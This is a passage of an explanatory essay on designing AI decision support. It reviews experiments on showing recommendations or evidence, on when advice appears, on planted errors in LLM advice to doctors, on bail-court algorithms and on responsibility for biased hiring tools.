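| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People who saw the evidence about every band had slightly better Brier scores than the rest. They followed the model's mistakes far less often than people who saw its prediction, rejected its correct predictions somewhat more often, and took about the same time. People who saw the unlabelled evidence had the worst Brier scores, because people can't do much with evidence when they don't know what it is evidence for.

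The researchers picked the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. This favours any design that makes people less likely to follow the model, and no bank would knowingly buy a model with that error rate. We can estimate the results with a more accurate model by assuming that people would behave as they did in the experiment, and that everyone who departed from a wrong prediction would find the right band.

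| Model's accuracy | People right, with a prediction | People right, with evidence about all bands |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 61% |
| 75% | 68% | 68% |
| 90% | 77% | 73% |

On these assumptions, predictions start to outperform evidence when the model is right about 76% of the time. That threshold would be lower if some of the people who rejected a wrong prediction chose the other wrong band, and higher if people checked a better model less carefully, as the recruiters with high-quality AI did. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that evidence works better than a recommendation from an accurate system. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show that any of the displays improved on people's own judgement.

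In a smaller experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their answers. Those who saw the evidence about all three bands used it more than the other participants did, and they noticed when two bands had about equal support, which people who saw a single prediction could not do. But when all the evidence points the same way, it works like a recommendation and can be just as wrong. For one house, everything on the screen supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everybody chose medium, but the house was in the high band.

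### How much evidence is enough?

We can't tell from accuracy alone whether a design has changed how much evidence people demand. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures this separately. Suppose Ana and Ben each check 200 loan applications for forged accounts, half of which are forged. Ana flags 80 of the forged applications and 20 of the honest ones. Ben flags 90 forged applications and 34 honest ones.

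The hit rate H is the share of forged applications a person flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of honest ones. The function Z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.8) is about 0.84. Then:

d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Sensitivity, d', measures how well someone tells forged applications from honest ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they need before flagging a file. It is 0 for someone who leans neither way, positive for someone who needs more evidence than that, and negative for someone who needs less.

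| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.34 | 1.69 | −0.43 | 78% |

Ana and Ben are almost equally accurate at spotting forgeries, but forgeries are rare in practice. If only 10 of 1,000 applications were forged, Ana would catch about 8 and wrongly flag 198 honest applicants. Ben would catch about 9 and wrongly flag about 337.

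Ben's threshold is better than Ana's if a missed forgery costs the bank a lot of money and a second look takes five minutes, but hers is better if flagged applicants lose their loans. A design that makes Ana use Ben's threshold changes who is harmed by the mistakes, and the bank wouldn't notice if it only tracked accuracy.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether recommendations have this effect. Their 290 participants solved puzzles by deciding whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of which were meant to mislead them. The researchers generated the AI advice in advance with GPT-4, and it was right 70% of the time. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

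The researchers compared four kinds of AI help with a control group that had none. The groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly, but their thresholds did.

| AI help | Threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | 0.19 lower |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | 0.34 lower |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | 0.21 lower |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | 0.09 lower, not significant |

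People with a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision on average, and people who explored the evidence without one took 48.5. People with a plain or explained recommendation also had lower thresholds in the test than in the practice puzzles, which suggests they needed less evidence as they got used to the advice. Tools for exploring alternatives didn't undo the effect when people also had a recommendation.

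Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations lower people's standards of evidence and that hypothesis-driven support preserves them. However, they report only how each AI group's threshold compares with the control group's. The plain recommendation lowered the threshold significantly and hypothesis-driven support didn't, but this doesn't establish a difference between the two. Their thresholds differ by 0.10. Each comparison with the control group has a standard error of 0.06, so if the groups were about equal in size, the difference is roughly 1.7 standard errors, slightly too small to be significant by the usual standard. The difference between an explained recommendation and hypothesis-driven support is 0.25, which would easily be significant.

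The direction of the effect could also be explained by how cautious the participants already were. The baseline threshold in the statistical model was 1.16, which is very cautious. If it describes a typical participant, these people often denied that a theme was there when it was, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Anyone who answers "no" too often will shift this way if they sometimes follow advice that is "yes" about as often as it should be. The same advice might raise the threshold of people who answer "yes" too readily. The bank would therefore need to know its officers' thresholds to predict which way a recommendation would push them.

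Benk and Miller add that experts are just as susceptible as novices. Their experts were members of the public who knew more about this kind of task, not professionals. They solved the puzzles better but had about the same threshold as everyone else. However, a similar threshold doesn't mean that a recommendation moved it as far, and the reported results don't show whether it did.

### Trauma teams did better with recommendations

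An experiment with professionals supports the opposite conclusion. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, recruited 35 surgeons, doctors and other clinicians who treat badly injured children. Each worked through 12 simulated cases based on real patients, and most of the cases were hard to decide. A voice reported the injuries and examination findings for about 90 seconds, and the clinician had until 30 seconds after the report ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

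In three cases the clinicians had no AI. In three more, a display collected the findings as they came in and marked the abnormal ones. In the other six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end of the report. Nine of each clinician's twelve recommendations were right.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
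| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Clinicians made better decisions with both information and a recommendation from the AI than with no AI. Information alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but it was also not significantly worse than information with a recommendation. The experiment therefore can't show whether adding the recommendation helped.

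The timing makes that even less certain. The recommendation came so late that in about a third of the 408 decisions the clinicians had already moved on to the next case. They switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times after a correct recommendation appeared, and to a wrong answer twice after an incorrect one. The two displays looked the same until the recommendation appeared, yet the answers clinicians settled on during the report, before that point, were right 64% of the time with the combined display and 55% of the time with information alone. Later corrections therefore explain only part of the combined display's apparent benefit. The rest must come from something other than the recommendations, perhaps chance or the mix of cases.

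It was also a limited test of Miller's idea, because the display marked abnormal findings rather than setting out the evidence for and against a transfusion. Mastrianni and colleagues think a different summary might have prompted more reflection. Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve ignored them. One doctor found even a wrong recommendation useful because it made them stop and think.

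They worried much less about the summary of findings, which several regarded as objective. That could be a mistake, because a summary can emphasise the wrong finding or play down something nobody has reported yet, as one surgical trainee pointed out. It is harder to dispute a display that seems only to list facts than to reject a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the display should also list what is missing.

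### Naming the move or flagging the moment

A system can also alert people to an important decision without giving any information about the options. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this for their 2025 paper *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 titled masters. In some games, the software named the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged those moments, and in the rest it gave no help.

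When the software named the move, players improved most on that move, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the following moves, which they played without help. When it only flagged the moment, players improved less on that move but also played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. Expert players got over 70% as much benefit from a flag as from a named move, while weaker players benefited less from flags.

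Poulidis and colleagues believe that naming the move interrupts the player's thinking and reduces effort. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues identify another possible cause in their own work on chess, *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. The best move is best only if the player follows it up correctly, which a human may fail to do. A strong engine might sacrifice a bishop for an attack that wins in nine moves, but a club player who makes the sacrifice and then misses the fourth move has lost a bishop for nothing. If this is the cause, recommending a slightly weaker move that the player understands might work better than withholding the recommendation.

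The same thing can happen outside chess. The software might recommend that the officer restructure the bakery's debts in a way she has never tried, and then offer no help when the baker misses the second payment. This problem doesn't arise when somebody else must carry out the decision or when the decision ends the matter.

A flag also influences judgement. A chess player who is told that a position is critical knows there is something to find, and knowing that is often much of the difficulty. Somebody also has to decide which moments deserve a flag, and people may pay less attention when none appears.

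### Do explanations make people rely too much?

Designers often respond to over-reliance by adding an explanation to the recommendation, but this has a poor record. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the experiments. In some, explanations helped people rely on AI more appropriately, but in many others they made little difference to accuracy or increased over-reliance. Le and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it is right. If so, an explanation will help people when the system is right and hurt them when it is wrong, as the heatmaps did with the radiologists.

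The newest evidence is consistent with this. In the word puzzles, a recommendation with an explanation lowered the threshold by 0.34, and one without lowered it by 0.19. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors by the same rough calculation as before, so the explanation probably lowered the threshold further. But a lower threshold doesn't necessarily mean people followed wrong advice, and accuracy didn't measurably fall.

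Part of the problem may be that people hardly read explanations. Miller cites research in which participants became more confident in their decisions when given explanations that contained no useful information. Simply having an explanation seems to have reassured them.

According to Mastrianni and colleagues, explanations may help more when the task is hard or a good result pays well, because people then have a reason to study them. The kind of explanation may matter too. One that shows how the advice would change if the facts were different gives the reader something to check, while a list of the features that counted most can simply give reasons to agree.

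The software can also comment on the person's reasons instead of defending its own. Reicherts and colleagues built an investment assistant in which users write down what they plan to buy and sell and why, and a language model inserts comments into that text. They compared it with an assistant that simply recommends funds by having 21 people use both. Commenting on users' own plans fitted better with how they thought and led to slightly better portfolios, while the recommendations took less effort and gave people more new ideas. Preferences were evenly split. Twenty-one people are too few to establish a small difference in results, but the trade-off makes sense, because an assistant that starts from the officer's plan to fund the garage may improve that plan without making her think of the nursery.

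### When to use which

In an open choice like the one between the bakery and the garage, the software shouldn't recommend either one, but evidence for and against still helps with the predictions the choice depends on, such as whether each business will repay.

If there is a right answer, a recommendation is the better choice when the system is clearly more accurate than the person and has all the information the person has. The house-price figures suggest that withholding an accurate prediction would lead to fewer right answers overall. A recommendation also suits decisions that leave no time for deliberation. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot who has to turn at once to avoid another aircraft. Novices often need recommendations too, but those learning the job shouldn't get one every time.

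Showing the evidence makes more sense when the system is often wrong, or when the person knows things it doesn't. A loan officer who has met the garage owner can add what she learned to the evidence on the screen, but she can't easily add it to a score of 70. Showing the evidence also makes sense when a wrong "yes" does serious harm, as when an investigator wrongly accuses someone of fraud, though the support for this comes from experiments with word puzzles. The chess results suggest that people who must handle the next steps themselves should do some of the thinking at the start.

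The extra time needed to explore evidence matters more when people make many decisions. In the word puzzles, exploring the evidence took about 20 seconds longer than reading a recommendation. That is negligible for three loans, but an employee who clears 100 fraud alerts a day would need an extra half hour, and would probably start skipping the evidence within the first week.

Many designers will want to show both. In an aviation study that Reicherts and colleagues describe, pilots accepted a display of relevant information better than recommendations and over-relied on it less. They decided fastest when they had both. The combined display also did best in the trauma experiment, but in the word puzzles, evidence tools did nothing to offset a recommendation's effect on people's thresholds. One difference is that the trauma clinicians had usually made up their minds before the recommendation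 arrived, so timing may matter as much as content.

A bank can use different designs for different loans. When the choice isn't open, the software can recommend the top-ranked option if the repayment model has a good record with similar businesses. If the model's record is poor, the software can show the evidence about repayment and leave the judgement to the officer.

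## Choosing when the advice appears

A loan officer could see the software's advice before she opens the files, or only after she has written down which business she would fund. She could also get it only when she asks, or only in cases the designer has chosen. The same advice could affect her decision differently in each of these arrangements.

The order matters because of anchoring. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) treats an AI recommendation as an anchor from which people often don't adjust far enough. If the officer sees "bakery" first, she needs a reason to choose anything else, but if she has already settled on the garage, she needs a reason to give it up. She therefore tends to adopt the system's mistakes when the advice comes early and to keep her own when it comes late.

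Advice on request depends on the decision-maker noticing that she needs help. That works for a file that puzzles her, but not for one she has confidently misread. If advice instead appears only in selected cases, the designer has to estimate when the system is more likely to be right than she is.

Time pressure seems to make people anchor more strongly on whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. Mastrianni and colleagues compare two experiments on this. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction from the start and asked them to predict students' performance. Those with more time moved further away from wrong AI predictions. Cao and colleagues had people answer counting and spatial problems before seeing any advice, and those with more time were more willing to replace their own answer with the system's. Swaroop and colleagues describe Cao's results as more mixed, because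 time pressure raised or lowered reliance on the advice depending on the task and when the pressure began.

### Making people answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Medicine and aviation have long used them. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One of their designs made people decide before they saw the recommendation. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with explaining the recommendation alone.

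*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the forcing designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. This is understandable, because a person who has already done all the work saves no effort when the system agrees with her. Mastrianni and colleagues mention eye doctors who disliked a similar safeguard because it made them justify some of their decisions. The designs also worked best for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may help least with the people who are least likely to check the system's advice.

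A more serious problem is that answering first can make people accept less advice, whether it is right or wrong. Someone who has just spent three minutes on a file has several reasons for her own answer and has seen none for the system's. She has those reasons even when her answer is wrong, so she resists good advice too.

Whether it helps to show the advice last depends on who is usually right when the person and the software disagree. Suppose a loan officer and the software disagree about 30 loans, and in each case one of them is right. She accepts the software's answer 80% of the time if she sees it before making her own judgement, and 50% of the time if she sees it afterwards.

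| Who is right in the 30 disagreements | Right answers, advice first | Right answers, own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Software 20, officer 10 | 18 | 15 |
| Software 10, officer 20 | 12 | 15 |

Answering before seeing the advice helps here only if the decision-maker is right in more than half of the cases where she and the AI disagree. It would help more if she could then tell good advice from bad, so the design has to help her do that as well as slow her down.

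### Treating aliens against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues tested the order of advice on 159 people who played doctors to sick aliens. Each alien came with a set of rules for working out which medicine matched its symptoms. The best medicine earned a full point and an acceptable one earned half a point. The AI scored 70% on average. Participants had no AI, advice first, advice after an initial answer, or an unpredictable mixture of the three. A timer ran during half of their shifts, with these results:

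| Help | Score | Seconds per alien | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 41 | |
| Advice first | 72% | 39 | 56% |
| Own answer first | 75% | 56 | 42% |
| Mixture | 65% | 44 | 65% |

The three-point difference between advice first and own answer first is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance, but the 17-second difference is not due to chance. At these speeds, someone who saw the advice first would treat 92 aliens in an hour and score about 66 points, while someone who answered first would treat 64 and score about 48. If patients are waiting, answering first means treating far fewer of them for a small and uncertain gain in accuracy.

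Participants carried their hurried habits into the untimed shifts, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which 316 people had a timer either throughout or not at all. The arrangements that included AI didn't differ significantly in score, speed or over-reliance when there was no timer. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were faster and followed bad advice more often, but scored about the same as the others. They presumably gained as much from accepting good advice quickly as they lost by accepting bad advice.

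Showing advice only sometimes can lead people to rely on it too much. In the second experiment, when there was no timer, people who saw advice first on only some puzzles overrelied on it more often than people who always saw it first. An earlier study by Noti and Chen had found the same. But occasional advice can also work when there is a basis for choosing when to show it. Noti and Chen trained a model to display predictions about reoffending only where the AI was more likely than the person to be right, and joint performance improved. In the alien puzzles, by contrast, the advice came and went at random.

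### Doctors who saw the advice before or after

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) assigned 70 American doctors to see an analysis from a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after doing their own. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which order each doctor had followed marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

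Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). In the AI-second group, seeing the advice raised this part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

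However, the second opinion was less independent than it looked, because doctors in that group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The instructions told the model to analyse the case first, but in a sample of 29 cases its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it was not given the doctor's answers. The AI-first group may therefore have done better partly because it received better advice.

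Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published case records in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 65.8% of runs when the model had not seen the clinician's analysis, and in 93.5% when it had. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, seeing the analysis made the models include that diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o and zero for one version of Gemini 3 Pro, so a hospital should test the model it uses. A simple remedy for any model is to have the system finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's, and keep that analysis hidden until the doctor has committed to an answer.

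*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly people hold on to their first answers. The researchers gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, difficult cases and asked for up to three diagnoses. Some of them then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answers. Their lists included the right diagnosis 25.4% of the time before the suggestion and 57.5% afterwards. But they corrected their answers in only 85 of the 178 cases where they were wrong and GPT-5 was right.

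Only one of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but this is weak evidence that doctors resist bad advice. The 69 appear to be all the right first answers in that group, and GPT-5 was right about most cases, so few of these doctors can have seen a wrong suggestion.

The comparison group, which never saw AI advice, got 37.2% right, while the AI group got 25.4% right on its first attempt. The difference could be due to chance or to the AI group being somewhat less experienced. But people may also try less hard when they know they will get help and can change their answer. If so, forcing a first judgement doesn't produce the independent judgement the designer wanted, and the 20-point gain over the comparison group is a fairer estimate of the benefit than the 32 points by which doctors improved on their own first answers.

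Giving advice on request had the worst results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked with or without access to a language model, and access made almost no difference.

| Trial | When the advice appeared | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | On request | 74% | 76% | 92% |
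| Everett and colleagues | After own answer | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues | Before own answer | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | After own answer | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Goh's and Everett's trials used the same cases and marking scheme, and comparing them suggests that doctors may do better when the advice comes at a fixed point in their work than when they are left to ask for it. But Everett's doctors also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in Goh's trial. Doctors with AI did not score higher than the model alone in any of the four rows, though written cases favour the model because somebody has already taken the history and chosen the relevant facts.

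Advice can also arrive while the person is still gathering information. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice in 260 consultations. In some, a screen showed possible diagnoses and suggested questions during the conversation. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with this help and 62.3% without it, and consultations with it took 10.7% longer. The company that makes the assistant is among the authors' affiliations.

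The researchers also ran the assistant silently in consultations where doctors couldn't see its advice. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Many experiments count every agreement with wrong advice as over-reliance, but this comparison suggests that much of that agreement may be people making the same mistake independently.

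### Planting errors in the advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of how wrong advice affects doctors. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. They were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

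Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The averages for the flawed set include the three cases without errors. If scores on those cases didn't drop, scores on the other three must have dropped by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The doctors given the flawed set did worse even though they had been trained and were free to ignore the advice.

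Real systems may be harder to resist, because people see them get many cases right before seeing an error. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms imitated this by making the first ten suggestions correct, so that the system would seem credible, and then making 12 of the next 40 wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

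A warning about the specific case looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of these additions helped. The other models may also catch planted errors more easily than natural ones, since different models often make the same natural mistakes. Still, busy people can use this kind of warning to decide which recommendations to check most carefully.

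### One minute for each case

Suppose a bank employee reviews 60 suspicious payments an hour, each with a recommendation to block or release it. She has one minute per payment. A proper judgement of her own takes three minutes, so she can make at most 20 of them, and then 40 payments get no attention at all. If she gives every other payment t minutes, the number n of full judgements has to satisfy

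3n + t(60 − n) ≤ 60

| Time on each remaining payment | Full judgements per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 15 seconds | 16 |
| 30 seconds | 12 |
| 45 seconds | 6 |

Requiring staff to judge all 60 payments independently would create three hours of work for every hour of payments. Staff would comply by quickly clicking any answer to reveal the advice.

Say the bank settles on 12 full judgements. The software is unsure about 12 of the payments and wrong about 30% of those. It is confident about the other 48 and wrong about 5%, so it makes 3.6 errors in the first group and 2.4 in the second, or six an hour. Suppose the employee catches 70% of errors with a three-minute judgement, 30% with one minute and 20% with 30 seconds.

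| Plan | Errors caught per hour, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| One minute on every payment | 1.8 |
| Three minutes on 12 random payments, 30 seconds on the rest | 1.8 |
| Three minutes on the 12 unsure payments, 30 seconds on the rest | 3.0 |

Making full judgements on random payments has no benefit here. Making them on the unsure payments catches about 1.4 more errors in that group than spending a minute on each would. But she then catches only about 0.5 errors among the confident payments, instead of 0.7, and lets 1.9 through. The calculation leaves out correct recommendations that she overrules, which the bank would also need to count.

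Uncertainty shouldn't be the only basis for choosing which payments get a full judgement. A 30% chance of error on a $500 payment puts $150 at risk on average, while a 5% chance on a $20,000 payment puts $1,000 at risk, so the employee should spend the three minutes on the large payment. The bank also needs to find out whether the software's confident recommendations are wrong more often than they seem. If the employee spends two of the 12 full judgements each hour on randomly chosen payments where the software is confident, they catch about one fewer error every four hours, but after 100 hours the bank has 200 careful checks of these recommendations.

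Pranav Rajpurkar, a biomedical informatics researcher at Harvard Medical School, has proposed going further. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, he would let AI read the scans it is confident about and leave the rest to doctors, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. His team had found that AI assistance did not improve the performance of 227 radiologists on average, because they gave its output too little weight. At the bank, this plan would give the employee five minutes for each of the 12 unsure payments. But the software would decide the other 48 itself instead of supporting her decisions, and nobody would check them. She would therefore have to catch more than 83% of the errors in the unsure group to match the three she catches under the best plan in the table.

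### Slow decisions and emergencies

For a decision that can wait a few minutes, the person should answer before seeing the system's advice. She may know something the system doesn't, and she is more likely to use that knowledge if she hasn't yet seen an answer. Answering first also keeps her in practice, though the trials don't show that it improves average scores. The system should complete its analysis separately and reveal it only after she has recorded a provisional choice and her main reason. If the two answers differ, she needs time to find out why, because people in a hurry stay with what they first thought. She should write down one fact that would make the system right and one that would make her right, then check whichever is quicker to verify. If records show that the system is right in most of these disagreements and that she rarely adds information, it should show its advice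 first.

In an emergency, the advice should come first and as early as possible, if the system has a good record in similar emergencies. Late advice may be useless, as it was for the trauma clinicians who had often moved on before the recommendation appeared. Nobody can deliberate for three minutes during an engine fire, so the organisation has to deliberate beforehand. It should choose one check that takes a few seconds and would expose the most dangerous mistake, and train people to do that check every time. For example, a pilot following a checklist instruction to shut down the left engine would look at that engine's instruments before touching the switch.

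## Making it possible to disagree and to answer for the decision

A loan officer may decide to fund a garage, see the software recommend a bakery instead, and fund the bakery despite being unconvinced, because she knows her manager will question her if the garage defaults but not if the bakery does. Better evidence and timing won't help her, because nothing was wrong with her judgement. She needs to be able to act on her judgement, and somebody has to be able to answer for the result.

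### When disagreement has a price

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who must release or detain a defendant before trial. Most models treat advice as information, which affects her decision by changing her estimate of the risk. In this one, a recommendation can also change her decision without changing her estimate, because going against it leaves her worse off in some way.

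Suppose that detaining someone does 0.4 units of harm and a new offence does 1. Releasing a person who will offend with probability p then does p units of harm on average, so the judge should release anyone whose p is below 0.4. Her estimate of p already includes whatever she learned from the advice. Now suppose that releasing someone against a recommendation to detain also brings her paperwork and awkward questions, which she counts as another 0.1 units. She then releases these defendants only if p + 0.1 is below 0.4, so only if p is below 0.3. Those between 0.3 and 0.4 stay in jail although she thinks they should be released. If 20 of them have a p of 0.35, she expects that 13 would not have offended.

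The judge in this example incurs the 0.1 penalty whether or not the release goes wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess treat that as an extension. In their main model, the penalty applies only if she rejects the advice and turns out to be wrong, as when a released defendant commits a crime and the newspapers find out what the software recommended. If the flat penalty were 0.5, she would detain someone she knew to be harmless, because releasing them would score 0 + 0.5, which is worse than the 0.4 for detaining them. A penalty only for mistakes can't have this effect, because a judge who is certain expects no mistake. It has the most effect in hard cases, where she might be wrong whatever she does.

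These penalties are usually lopsided. Everyone can see when a released defendant offends, but no one can see whether a detained defendant would have behaved. A doctor is similarly unlikely to be sued for ordering an unnecessary test. The penalty can also be psychological. McLaughlin and Spiess show that people will behave as the model predicts if they treat the recommended action as normal and weigh losses relative to it more heavily than gains.

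They illustrate the effect with a simple example. The judge and the software each see a number between 0 and 1 that the other can't see, and the defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If all values are equally likely and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the numbers of mistakes per 100 defendants are as follows. The last column assumes the extreme case of a judge who never dares to release anyone the software recommends detaining.

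| The software's advice | Judge free to disagree | Judge who never releases against advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 |
| "Detain" for the riskier half, "release" for the rest | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| "Detain" for the riskiest third, "release" for the rest | 13.9 | 16.7 |
| "Detain" for the riskiest fifth, "don't know" for the next two fifths, "release" for the rest | 9 | 10 |

Fear of disagreeing halves the benefit of the advice in the second row. In other settings, where the judge faces serious consequences for disagreeing and has much more information than the software, any recommendation can be worse than none.

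McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving the hard-to-reject recommendation less often, as in the third row. The "don't know" in the last row helps more, because the judge learns that the case is borderline and has no recommendation to go against. Where judges see a risk score instead of a recommendation, they may read a high score as advice to detain, so the software could withhold middling scores. But that removes information, which would harm a judge who felt free to disagree and bring her no benefit. In this model, if a judge already sees the full score, adding a recommendation can only distort her decision.

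All these remedies leave the penalty for disagreement in place. They may also require the software to recommend release for someone it would detain if it were deciding alone. The model assumes that the judge knows this and interprets the advice correctly, but a real judge who found out might stop trusting the advice. A court that can remove the extra 0.1 would do better to remove it. However, if a judge detains people far too readily, a penalty for rejecting lenient advice may improve her decisions.

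### What happened in the bail courts

Courts often introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which changes decisions. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* describes an exception in Kentucky, where judges already had algorithmic predictions when the state introduced recommendations. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases with and without the recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

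Albright points out that if recommendations worked only by changing the judges' predictions, these recommendations should have had no effect, because the predictions were already available. The likelier explanation is that a judge who follows a lenient recommendation has less to fear if the defendant offends. In both Kentucky and the model, the consequences of a mistake for the judge depend on the advice, but the judge in the model detains people because she is afraid to reject the advice, whereas the Kentucky judges released people because it protected them.

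The protection may not have reached all defendants equally. In slides for an earlier version of the study, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. The evidence about judges' motives is also indirect. Even without fearing blame, judges could have changed their behaviour because they took the new recommendations as a sign of what the state considered normal.

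Other evidence suggests that judges can resist recommendations. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found that risk assessment tools had little or no effect on incarceration rates, although they recommended less incarceration for many defendants. Judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the tools. These findings are compatible with a large effect on bail in marginal cases, but they suggest that the difficulty of disagreeing did not deter every judge.

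It is also not obvious that people should disagree with recommendations more often. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. This is a good reason to doubt a judge who claims to see something the software missed. A small penalty for overriding might discourage careless overrides, but the judges who still overrode the algorithm would be those who worry least about blame, who aren't necessarily those who know most about the defendant.

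### Herbert and the biased tool

If a person is too afraid to disagree, it seems unfair to hold her fully responsible for agreeing. Kozlovski distinguishes three senses of "responsible" with the story of Herbert, who makes the final hiring decisions at his company. He interviews the applicants for a job, ranks them himself, hires Abigail and rejects April. April complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel finds him responsible.

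The panel might mean that Herbert is accountable, so that it is fair to blame or punish him. That requires him to have known enough about what he was doing and had enough control over it. It might mean that he is answerable, because he is the person who can explain and justify the decision. Or it might mean that the decision is attributable to him, because it expresses his values. If he rejected April out of prejudice, he is responsible in all three senses.

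In another version, which Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues, the company gives Herbert software that recommends whom to exclude but doesn't explain why. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, and Herbert has good reason to think it is fair. He follows its advice and rejects April.

April suffers the same discrimination, but now Herbert doesn't seem responsible in any of the three senses, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. He didn't know that he was discriminating, so Baum and colleagues think he isn't accountable. He can explain why he trusted the software but not why it rejected April, so he can only pass on its recommendation. And since he had no prejudice against her, the decision doesn't show that he is a racist.

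The gap in responsibility may be smaller than it looks. If April's application was on Herbert's desk and he never opened it, he can fairly take some blame for that. The supplier should answer for selling a biased product, and the accreditor for approving it. But neither of them considered April's application, and she may still find nobody who can tell her why she didn't get the job.

### Tracking and tracing

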